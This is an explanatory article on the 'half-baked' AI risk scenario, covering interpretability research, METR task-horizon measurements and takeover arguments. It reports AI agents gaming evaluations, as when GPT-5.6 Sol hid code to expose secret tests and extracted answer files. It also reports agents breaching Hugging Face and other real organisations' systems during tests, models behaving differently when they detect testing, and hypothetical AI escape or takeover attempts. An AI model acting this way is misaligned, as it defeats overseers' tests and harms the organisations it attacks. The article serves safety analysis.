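# The "half-baked" AI scenario: harm from a partly capable, self-aware system that its makers do not yet understand

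## What the scenario claims and where it comes from

The "half-baked" AI scenario is a hypothesis about how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm in the near term. In it, a company builds an AI system that people put to work before it is finished. The system is very good at some things, such as writing software or breaking into computer networks, and unreliable at others, such as judging when to stop. It works for long stretches without anyone approving each step, and it has some usable knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Its developers do not yet understand how it arrives at its actions. It makes a seriously harmful decision, and by the time anyone works out why, the damage is irreversible. The scenario involves no superintelligence, which the *Superintelligence FAQ* defines as a mind much more intelligent than any human.

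The label is informal and has no known author, though the idea behind it goes back to at least 1960. As an argument it has five premises:

1. Developers can build and use an AI system without understanding how it works.
2. The system can be capable enough to do real damage while its judgement is poor.
3. It can become aware of itself and its situation in a way that affects its choices.
4. It can make harmful decisions that nobody intended.
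5. The harm can pass the point of correction before understanding arrives.

"Decision" here means only that the system selects one action over others. Nobody has to suppose a human-like intention behind the selection.

Some of the premises matter more than others. For serious and lasting harm to happen, a system must be able to cause it (half of premise 2), select the harmful action (premise 4), and be in a setting that lets it carry the action out (premise 5). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel on AI, gives a very similar list in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The list includes neither self-awareness nor superintelligence. The panel, a body of 40 independent experts, found that all three conditions came together in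 the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at the company OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Premise 1 explains why the makers cannot see the harm coming. A machine they understood perfectly could still do harm, but there would be no race between damage and understanding. The poor judgement in premise 2 is one way for premise 4 to come true, but a system with excellent judgement and a bad goal would also make harmful decisions, possibly worse ones.

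Self-awareness strengthens the argument, because a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during the test. If it does, the results are a poorer guide to what it will do elsewhere. The argument does not depend on self-awareness, though, since the other premises would hold even if no AI system had any awareness at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a system's cognitive ability from its agency, meaning the way it selects and carries out actions, and requires consciousness for neither. On the same analysis, a system of fairly limited ability can matter a great deal if enough people use it or if it fills a critical role.

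Premise 5 has the least support so far. People halted the 2026 breach, and the panel's brief on the incident does not predict a severe loss of control. The brief also does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable, which seems right.

### The basic terms

Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to produce and work with language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how developers make one. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Whenever the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly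 adjusts the strengths of the connections. This process takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples.

The second stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

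No one writes down the rules that the finished model will follow. Both stages of training shape what the model does, but neither produces an explanation of how it does it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says that such systems are "grown" through something like trial and error, and that researchers do not understand how the results work. The commentary is advocacy, but the more measured survey by Bengio and colleagues also reports that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".

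An agent is a model that takes actions. Developers add software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and runs it in a loop in which it plans, takes a step, reads the result and plans again. This matters for safety even if the model itself stays the same, because an agent can act on its own bad answer, while a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens.

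Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that skipped the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer, while a model that wrote them out compared a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle and chose the coffee bean as the best fit. The text helps the model and gives developers something to read, though it may leave out part of what drives the model's behaviour.

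Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the system can reach, for instance by cutting off the internet or limiting access to files. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. A misaligned system need not be malicious, and may be competently doing what its training happened to reward.

### Three neighbouring scenarios

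According to *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, public debate about AI tends to focus on either mild harms, such as unemployment, or the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligent system that destroys humanity in pursuit of some arbitrary goal. The half-baked scenario lies somewhere in the large space between these extremes.

The paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a superintelligent takeover, is dangerous because it can outthink everyone who might stop it. A half-baked system only has to break something important faster than people can respond, and it may do so partly because it is incompetent.

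In human misuse, a person intends the harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an ill-intentioned expert who uses a model with powerful biological capabilities to develop a new biological weapon. The model could be working exactly as designed. In the half-baked scenario, nobody wants the harmful result, not even the person who gave the system its task.

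According to the same article, loss of control requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, although misuse does not. This directly challenges the scenario. Bengio and colleagues took a related view in February 2026, based on evidence published before December 2025. They held that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in the strong sense of a situation with no clear way back. The Hugging Face breach that summer does not refute either position if "loss of control" means something permanent, but it makes it hard to maintain that agents will stay within the limits people set for them until AGI arrives.

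The half-baked scenario most closely resembles ordinary software failure. Suppose a customer-service chatbot tells a bereaved passenger about a reduced fare that does not exist. The passenger loses some money, somebody notices, and the company corrects the mistake. The half-baked scenario differs mostly in how far an error can spread before a person catches it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as distinct properties. A robotic lawn mower has plenty of autonomy but almost none of the other two, so its failures affect only the garden. Errors by an equally autonomous agent with broad skills can spread much further, and the document notes that in some early incidents agents took irreversible harmful actions that their users had not anticipated. There is no sharp line between a malfunction and the half-baked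 scenario, because one gradually becomes the other as the system gains freedom and skill while its judgement lags behind.

### Wiener and the understanding that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the comforting popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was an existing program that played checkers.

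In its simplest form, such a program scores each possible move by weighing factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning version also stops from time to time to work out from past games which weights would have correlated best with winning, then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machine could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. Although people had chosen every factor, they no longer had fully effective control of the machine.

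The same program is an early example of partial capability. It was better than its maker at the game as a whole but clumsy in the endgame, because it applied one strategy from start to finish and that strategy stopped fitting once the board was nearly empty.

Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But machines work much faster than people, so an understanding of how they work "may be delayed until long after the task" is over, when criticism is of no use. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its makers, as long as it outperforms them at the task.

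Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough if the operator doesn't learn in time that it should be switched off. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but be unable to stand because the body sends back no information about its position. For example, the owner of an automated bottle factory set to maximum production may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that the machines should have stopped six months earlier.

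The most serious example is nuclear war. A learning machine would have to train on war games, because humanity would probably be gone before real nuclear wars provided enough experience to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed the nation. Wiener therefore advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running to be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

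These examples support different premises. In the bottle factory, the harm comes from a bad instruction, and the owner could have gone bankrupt even with a full understanding of the machinery. The checkers program behaved in ways its maker could not foresee, but it harmed nobody. Wiener had no real case in which unforeseeable behaviour caused harm. The lag in the article is mainly one of speed, whereas developers today can take their time studying a finished model and still fail to explain it. The article does allow for that, since it offers no assurance that understanding will come within any given number of years. Its argument does not involve self-awareness.

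### Krakovna and the missing explosion

Five years later the statistician I. J. Good raised a different worry about machines. A machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. By 2015, people discussing existential risk from AI (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) commonly had this scenario in mind. That made the risk easy to dismiss, because sceptics who found the explosion far-fetched could reject all other concerns about existential risk from AI along with it.

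In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine learning researcher Victoria Krakovna gave six reasons for expecting general AI to pose an existential risk even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. Krakovna still thought an explosion relatively likely.

One is that researchers, companies and governments all stand to gain from building the most powerful systems they can as fast as they can. Another is that a sufficiently advanced system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. A third is unintended consequences, which Krakovna illustrated with an experiment. The researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to try to produce an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. The algorithm instead produced a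 makeshift radio that picked up the required signal from nearby computers.

Two more reasons concern human values. The first is that they are hard to specify. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, but not told to value pedestrians, would be dangerous. The second is that a system could understand human values perfectly without adopting them, much as people understand the evolutionary function of a taste for sugar but eat sweets that don't serve it. The last reason is that a general AI would be hard to contain. With internet access, it could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and Krakovna predicted that many researchers would be tempted to skip the precautions because they were a nuisance. That prediction has held up well. The immediate lesson that the UN Scientific Panel on AI drew from the 2026 breach was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

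Less of this carries over to a half-baked system than the essay's title suggests. Krakovna does not assume an intelligence explosion, but does assume a system that can do most of what people can do and may well exceed them in important ways. The argument about self-protection and resources depends heavily on that competence. The circuit-board experiment is the essay's best evidence for the half-baked scenario, because the program that built the radio had no general intelligence. Krakovna's point that governments and academia respond slowly, and might not keep up even with an AI that took months or years to reach human level, also supports premise 5. AlexMennen (2017) later took up the same theme on the forum LessWrong, in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*.

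Sceptics replied to Krakovna in Mind Matters' *Are we risking a planetary AI intelligence explosion?* Eric Holloway thought the world was probably near "peak AI", because he believed progress came almost entirely from hardware improvements, which were nearing their limits. Brendan Dixon saw little or no progress towards general AI and wanted attention on present problems, such as biased software for screening job applicants. Some of these views have not held up well, since by 2025 AI systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

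But Dixon also complained that these machines lacked common sense, and feared that people would hand over control to them anyway for efficiency. In the same article, Jonathan Bartlett said the danger lies in people's false beliefs about what AI can do. Both meant this as a reason to worry less about a future of powerful machines. But when applied to systems that really are powerful at some things, their concern is close to premise 2.

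## Building a system without understanding how it works

Few people in the field dispute the first premise, that developers can build and use an AI system without understanding how it works. The AI company Anthropic has a team that researches interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour by its internal workings. On its home page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

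How worrying it is to build a system without understanding it depends on what "understanding" means. In Nautilus' *AI Has Already Run Us Over the Cliff*, the cognitive neuroscientist Chris Summerfield points out that the word has no widely agreed definition, and asks whether readers understand how a combustion engine works. A driver, a mechanic and a physicist could all say yes and mean different things.

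### Three kinds of understanding

Prediction means knowing what a system will do in given circumstances. A mechanistic explanation shows how the system's internal parts produce that behaviour, in enough detail to predict the effect of changing a part. A general theory of intelligence would cover every system that learns and plans, much as thermodynamics covers every heat engine.

People often have one of these without the others. A dog's owner can predict the dog's behavior very well without knowing anything about its brain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for much more work on explaining models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). In a footnote, he gives economies, snowflakes and human brain development as examples of things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

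Safety depends mostly on whether developers can predict what a system will do in situations that nobody has tried, including rare ones in which a mistake would do great harm. This is hard, but developers don't need a general theory of intelligence to find out, for example, whether an agent will delete a customer's files.

Understanding how a model works internally matters because it could help predict behaviour that observation alone cannot. Deception is the clearest case. Amodei compares looking for it in a model's outward behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The explanation would not have to be complete. Explaining the parts that govern lying, or what makes an agent stop and ask, would do more for safety than explaining how the model finds rhymes.

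### Why training produces no explanation

Amodei uses the example of a food delivery app to show how language models differ from ordinary software. If the app lets a customer tip the driver, that is because a programmer wrote that feature, and another programmer can find the code for it.

The main things a language model's developer chooses are the training data, the architecture (how the network's layers fit together and what operations they perform), and a formula that scores how good an output is. The strengths of the network's connections, called weights, start as random numbers. For each batch of examples, the training algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that improves the score. After enough rounds, the billions of weights together produce good outputs.

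This procedure doesn't require anyone to explain how the network works. The score depends only on the output, so two networks that give the same answers do equally well, even if one has a tidy internal method and the other a tangled one. The developer could record every adjustment, but would learn from the record only that each one improved the score at the time.

In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026), the blogger James Henry objects to calling AI a "black box" because the phrase conflates the claim that nobody can see a model's workings with the claim that nobody fully understands them yet. The first claim is true for a customer who can only exchange text with the model, but anyone who has the weights, including the developer, can read every number in it. Premise 1 depends only on the second claim.

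### A network that researchers did explain

The best-known full mechanistic explanation is of a very small network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that had learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 is 7.

There are only 12,769 possible questions of this kind. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the network trains on a random 30% of them (about 3,830) and is tested on the other 8,939. At first the network memorises the training questions and fails the test. Much later, it quite suddenly starts getting the test questions right. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

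Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing by the end. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the same algorithm, which has three steps:

1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle. For an input *a* it computes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates reached by turning through the angle *wa*. Here *w* is a whole number of full turns divided by 113.
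2. It combines the two inputs *a* and *b* with the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine. This gives the point reached by turning through both angles. A full turn leads back to the start, so the wrap-around at 113 takes care of itself.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is exactly 1 if *c* is correct and lower otherwise.

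With a single value of *w*, some wrong answers would score about 0.998, too close to the right answer's score. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values, and a wrong answer that scores high on one scores low on others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight such values.

Nobody had programmed trigonometry into the network. Nanda and colleagues found it by examining the network's weights and activity, then confirmed it by deleting parts of the calculation and checking the effect. Their account covers everything a mechanistic explanation should: what the network will answer, why, and what would break it.

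The explanation of how networks do modular addition has proved hard to extend, even to similar problems. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the mathematical tool behind the explanation, the Fourier transform, is specific to modular addition. When researchers applied it to networks that had learned modular multiplication, they saw every frequency instead of a handful, so these networks seemed to use a different method that was harder to understand.

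*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), published more than three years after the work on addition, attributes the messy results to the tool used to analyze the network. The network was turning multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3 once multiples of 7 are subtracted: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. A version of the Fourier transform suited to multiplication made this method clear. The network had been understandable all along, but someone had to guess the right way to analyze it.

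According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same addition task, so an explanation of one network may not hold for the next. In all of this work, the researchers also knew the mathematics of the task beforehand and could recognise sine waves. There is no textbook method for deciding when to ask a user's permission, so nobody knows what to look for in a network that makes that decision.

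The researcher may also find an explanation where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis falsely identified brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods can likewise give plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random. A researcher can check an explanation of a network with 12,769 possible inputs against all of them, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

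### Why averages are easier to forecast than abilities

Developers can often estimate from smaller training runs how well a larger model will predict text on average. This average covers an enormous number of predictions and many skills, so a sudden gain in one skill barely changes it. If a skill matters for one prediction in 100,000, a model could go from always getting those predictions wrong to always getting them right, and its average accuracy would rise by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

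The addition networks show how an ability can appear without warning. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method built up gradually while the network was still failing the test. The test score jumped only later, when the network shed its memorised answers, so anyone watching only the score could not have predicted the jump. They devised measures that reveal the gradual build-up, but they could do so only because they already knew which algorithm to look for. This is little help to a developer who wants warning of an ability that nobody has thought of.

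Bengio and colleagues expect large models to keep improving through 2030 but report substantial uncertainty about which new capabilities will emerge. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong writer testingthewaters quotes an observation by Nelson Elhage and colleagues that creators and users routinely discover unknown capabilities even years after a large model is trained. Harm in the half-baked scenario depends on these specific capabilities. A developer can forecast that the next model will be slightly better at predicting text without knowing whether it will be able to escape a sandbox.

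### Where interpretability stands

When Amodei wrote in 2025, the main obstacle seemed to be that most individual neurons (a network's processing units) responded to many unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several concepts into each neuron. To separate them, researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons, known as features, that each correspond to a single concept.

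Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model in this way. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so these were perhaps 3% of the total. Researchers could also trace a few chains of features, called circuits. For example, if someone asks the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with one for "capital" activates one for Austin. Amodei bet that there would be a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

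In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence and that most neurons were never a jumble of unrelated functions. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the patterns it detected were unrelated.

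Cammarata estimated that in one open language model about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns readers not to rely too heavily on the percentages. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

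Tigges, Kowal and colleagues followed in November with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts of a model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to judge whether a neuron would respond to a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison.

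In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for instance, adds the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

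The critics also made good points. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear label, that is a lot to follow for one token. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

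Cammarata's figure of 90% and Hilton's of 0.01% measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Cammarata was counting neurons whose job one can name, while Hilton was judging how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Henry mentions a worm with 302 neurons whose complete wiring diagram has been available since the 1980s, and biologists still argue about what the wiring does. Cammarata may well be right about the neurons, which would be very good news for the field, but knowing what individual neurons do isn't enough to predict what an agent will do on its 400th step.

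Two of the leading teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct use for safety. Its first author, Neel Nanda, was also the first author of the modular addition study. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

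Understanding how models work has become more urgent because developers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, and newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Companies also need this understanding to investigate real misbehaviour. Anthropic's inquiry into its own 2026 incidents did not find a root cause.

Partial methods can already be useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and another copy to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The more accurate the rebuilt snapshot, the more information the description must contain. In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being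 tested but had not written this in its output. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful description, the researchers checked their findings by other means. Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. But they helped show that most of the tested "unlearning" methods, meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied only on the model's answers could have thought the knowledge was gone.

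Safety never required a complete explanation, so this change of direction gives up less than it may seem to. It does mean that nobody should expect such an explanation soon.

### Steam engines and aspirin

People have often used things before they could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Henry similarly says of AI that being "not fully understood" is a very ordinary condition for a young field. Amodei's statement that the present lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is hard to accept as it stands.

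Engineers and doctors managed without theory because they could test their machines and treatments. A boiler that holds at well above its working pressure will very probably hold at its working pressure, even if its builders don't know what heat is. Still, exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the 19th century. Even with a pill, not knowing the mechanism was dangerous where testing had left a gap. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Its makers had not tested it properly for use in pregnancy, and researchers did not identify the protein responsible until 2010.

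AI agents make such gaps harder to close. Unlike an aspirin tablet, an agent chooses its own route through a task and may end up in situations that no tester listed. It may also behave differently when tested, whereas a boiler behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Henry, who is otherwise fairly unconcerned about the black box, accepts this and concludes that if a model acts differently under test, no number of passed tests proves anything. That goes a bit too far, since a test can still reveal a failure and a model may not recognise every test, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than it is for a boiler.

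A better analogy for the optimist might be an employee. Companies rely on employees without knowing how their brains work, even though people choose their actions and behave better when the boss is around. But employers have long experience of what people are like, and they can't put 10,000 copies of a new hire to work the next day. Developers have one advantage over employers because they can put a model through the same situation thousands of times and record everything that happens inside it.

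## What it means for an AI to be only partly capable

A system that nobody understands may still be fairly safe if it is too weak to do much damage or has good judgement. The second premise is that a system can be strong yet have poor judgement.

A partly capable AI matches or exceeds experts at some tasks but has unreliable judgement at others that matter for safety. The term refers to this unevenness, so a system can be partly capable even if its average performance is very high. Similarly, a surgeon with excellent technique who occasionally operates on the wrong patient would be too dangerous to employ.

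Leading AI systems in 2026 are uneven in this way. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. By then Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, after discounting evidence that the targets were real. These examples involve different companies' models, so they don't compare two skills in one model. But for a person, checking whose computers one is attacking is far easier than solving Navier–Stokes, and frontier models got that check wrong.

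### The task time horizon

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

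*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where *p* is 0.8, and it is always shorter.

A horizon of eight hours refers to the time a person would need, and agents usually finish much faster. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project beforehand, so an agent with this horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in a day.

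Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later figures from METR's data file, including these:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
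| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks almost twice as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro in one column and slightly less capable in the other. The results are too uncertain to be sure that the ranking reverses, but a model that is better at long tasks is not necessarily more dependable at shorter ones.

METR had warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure", added much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling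 roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple also isn't always equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

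This casts little doubt on the first half of premise 2, because an agent that can complete a week's work in software or computer security can use that ability to do real damage.

### What the horizon leaves out

An AI that succeeds half the time is impressive in research, where people can throw away the failures, but would be alarming as an agent with access to a company's payroll. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon from 17.4 hours to 3.1. A rough extrapolation of the same curve to 99% gives about three and a half minutes. High success rates matter most for safety, but METR (2026) says that nobody can fit horizons at 99% or above without much larger and better benchmarks.

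The 50% is also an average over very different tasks. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that handles one two-hour task flawlessly may therefore still fail the next one, even though both take a person the same time.

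Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and general computer use. METR reports similar exponential growth there but different absolute horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

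This is partly a result of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a program can immediately score a proof or a piece of code. A good choice of research direction may take a year to show results, and even then people may disagree about whether it was a good choice.

In its November update, METR tested some of this less checkable work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI similarly reported that its models did less well on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. Judgement is also improving, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline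 above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These tests measure research taste, not the ability to know when to stop or ask permission. A person can have excellent research taste and still be reckless with other people's property. The horizon doesn't measure restraint either, because it depends only on success. If one agent gets stuck and reports the problem, and another wipes the disk trying to get unstuck, both count as having failed the task.

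An agent can score better by ignoring limits. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

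GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of partial capability, since finding and exploiting such weaknesses takes skill. It is harder to say whether the fault lies in its judgement or its aims, so METR's evidence for the second half of premise 2 is suggestive but indirect. The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence, because the poor judgement in them affected real organisations.

### Do bugs protect people or endanger them?

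Long before these incidents, people disagreed about whether flaws in a powerful AI would be good or bad news. Optimists argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have bugs, as all complex software does, including false beliefs and bad habits of reasoning as well as crashes. Its developers would fix the bugs that showed up in its ordinary work, but they wouldn't debug the geopolitical skills of a system built to run a factory. To take over the world, it would have to do many things for which there are no training data, such as running a secret global conspiracy, and it would make mistakes.

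On this view, an AI above a certain threshold of capability can escape and try to attack humanity, and one above a second, higher threshold would succeed. If the thresholds are far apart, the world will see many failed attempts before one can succeed, and people will have time to study the systems that failed.

Errors compound over many steps, which supports the optimists' case. Metavert points out that a process with 20 steps, each 95% reliable, succeeds only 36% of the time. A takeover plan would surely have more steps, and many would be less reliable.

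One reply is that the gap between the thresholds may be small. AI went from beating good players at the board game Go to beating the best in a matter of months. The optimists answer that a Go program can play itself millions of times, whereas self-driving cars have to cope with freak events on real roads and took far longer than people expected. To them, world domination looks more like driving than like Go. That seems right, but it is harder to answer a second reply, that a system that knows its own weaknesses could wait and avoid any plan that requires skills it is weak in.

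In a 2023 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey considers a system that doesn't know its weaknesses. He assumes that AI progresses fairly steadily, that many different AIs are near the frontier, and that they are about as willing to take risks as people are. Some will judge their own abilities more accurately than others. He concludes that before any AGI is able to take over the world, there will probably be one that mistakenly believes it can, and it will try first.

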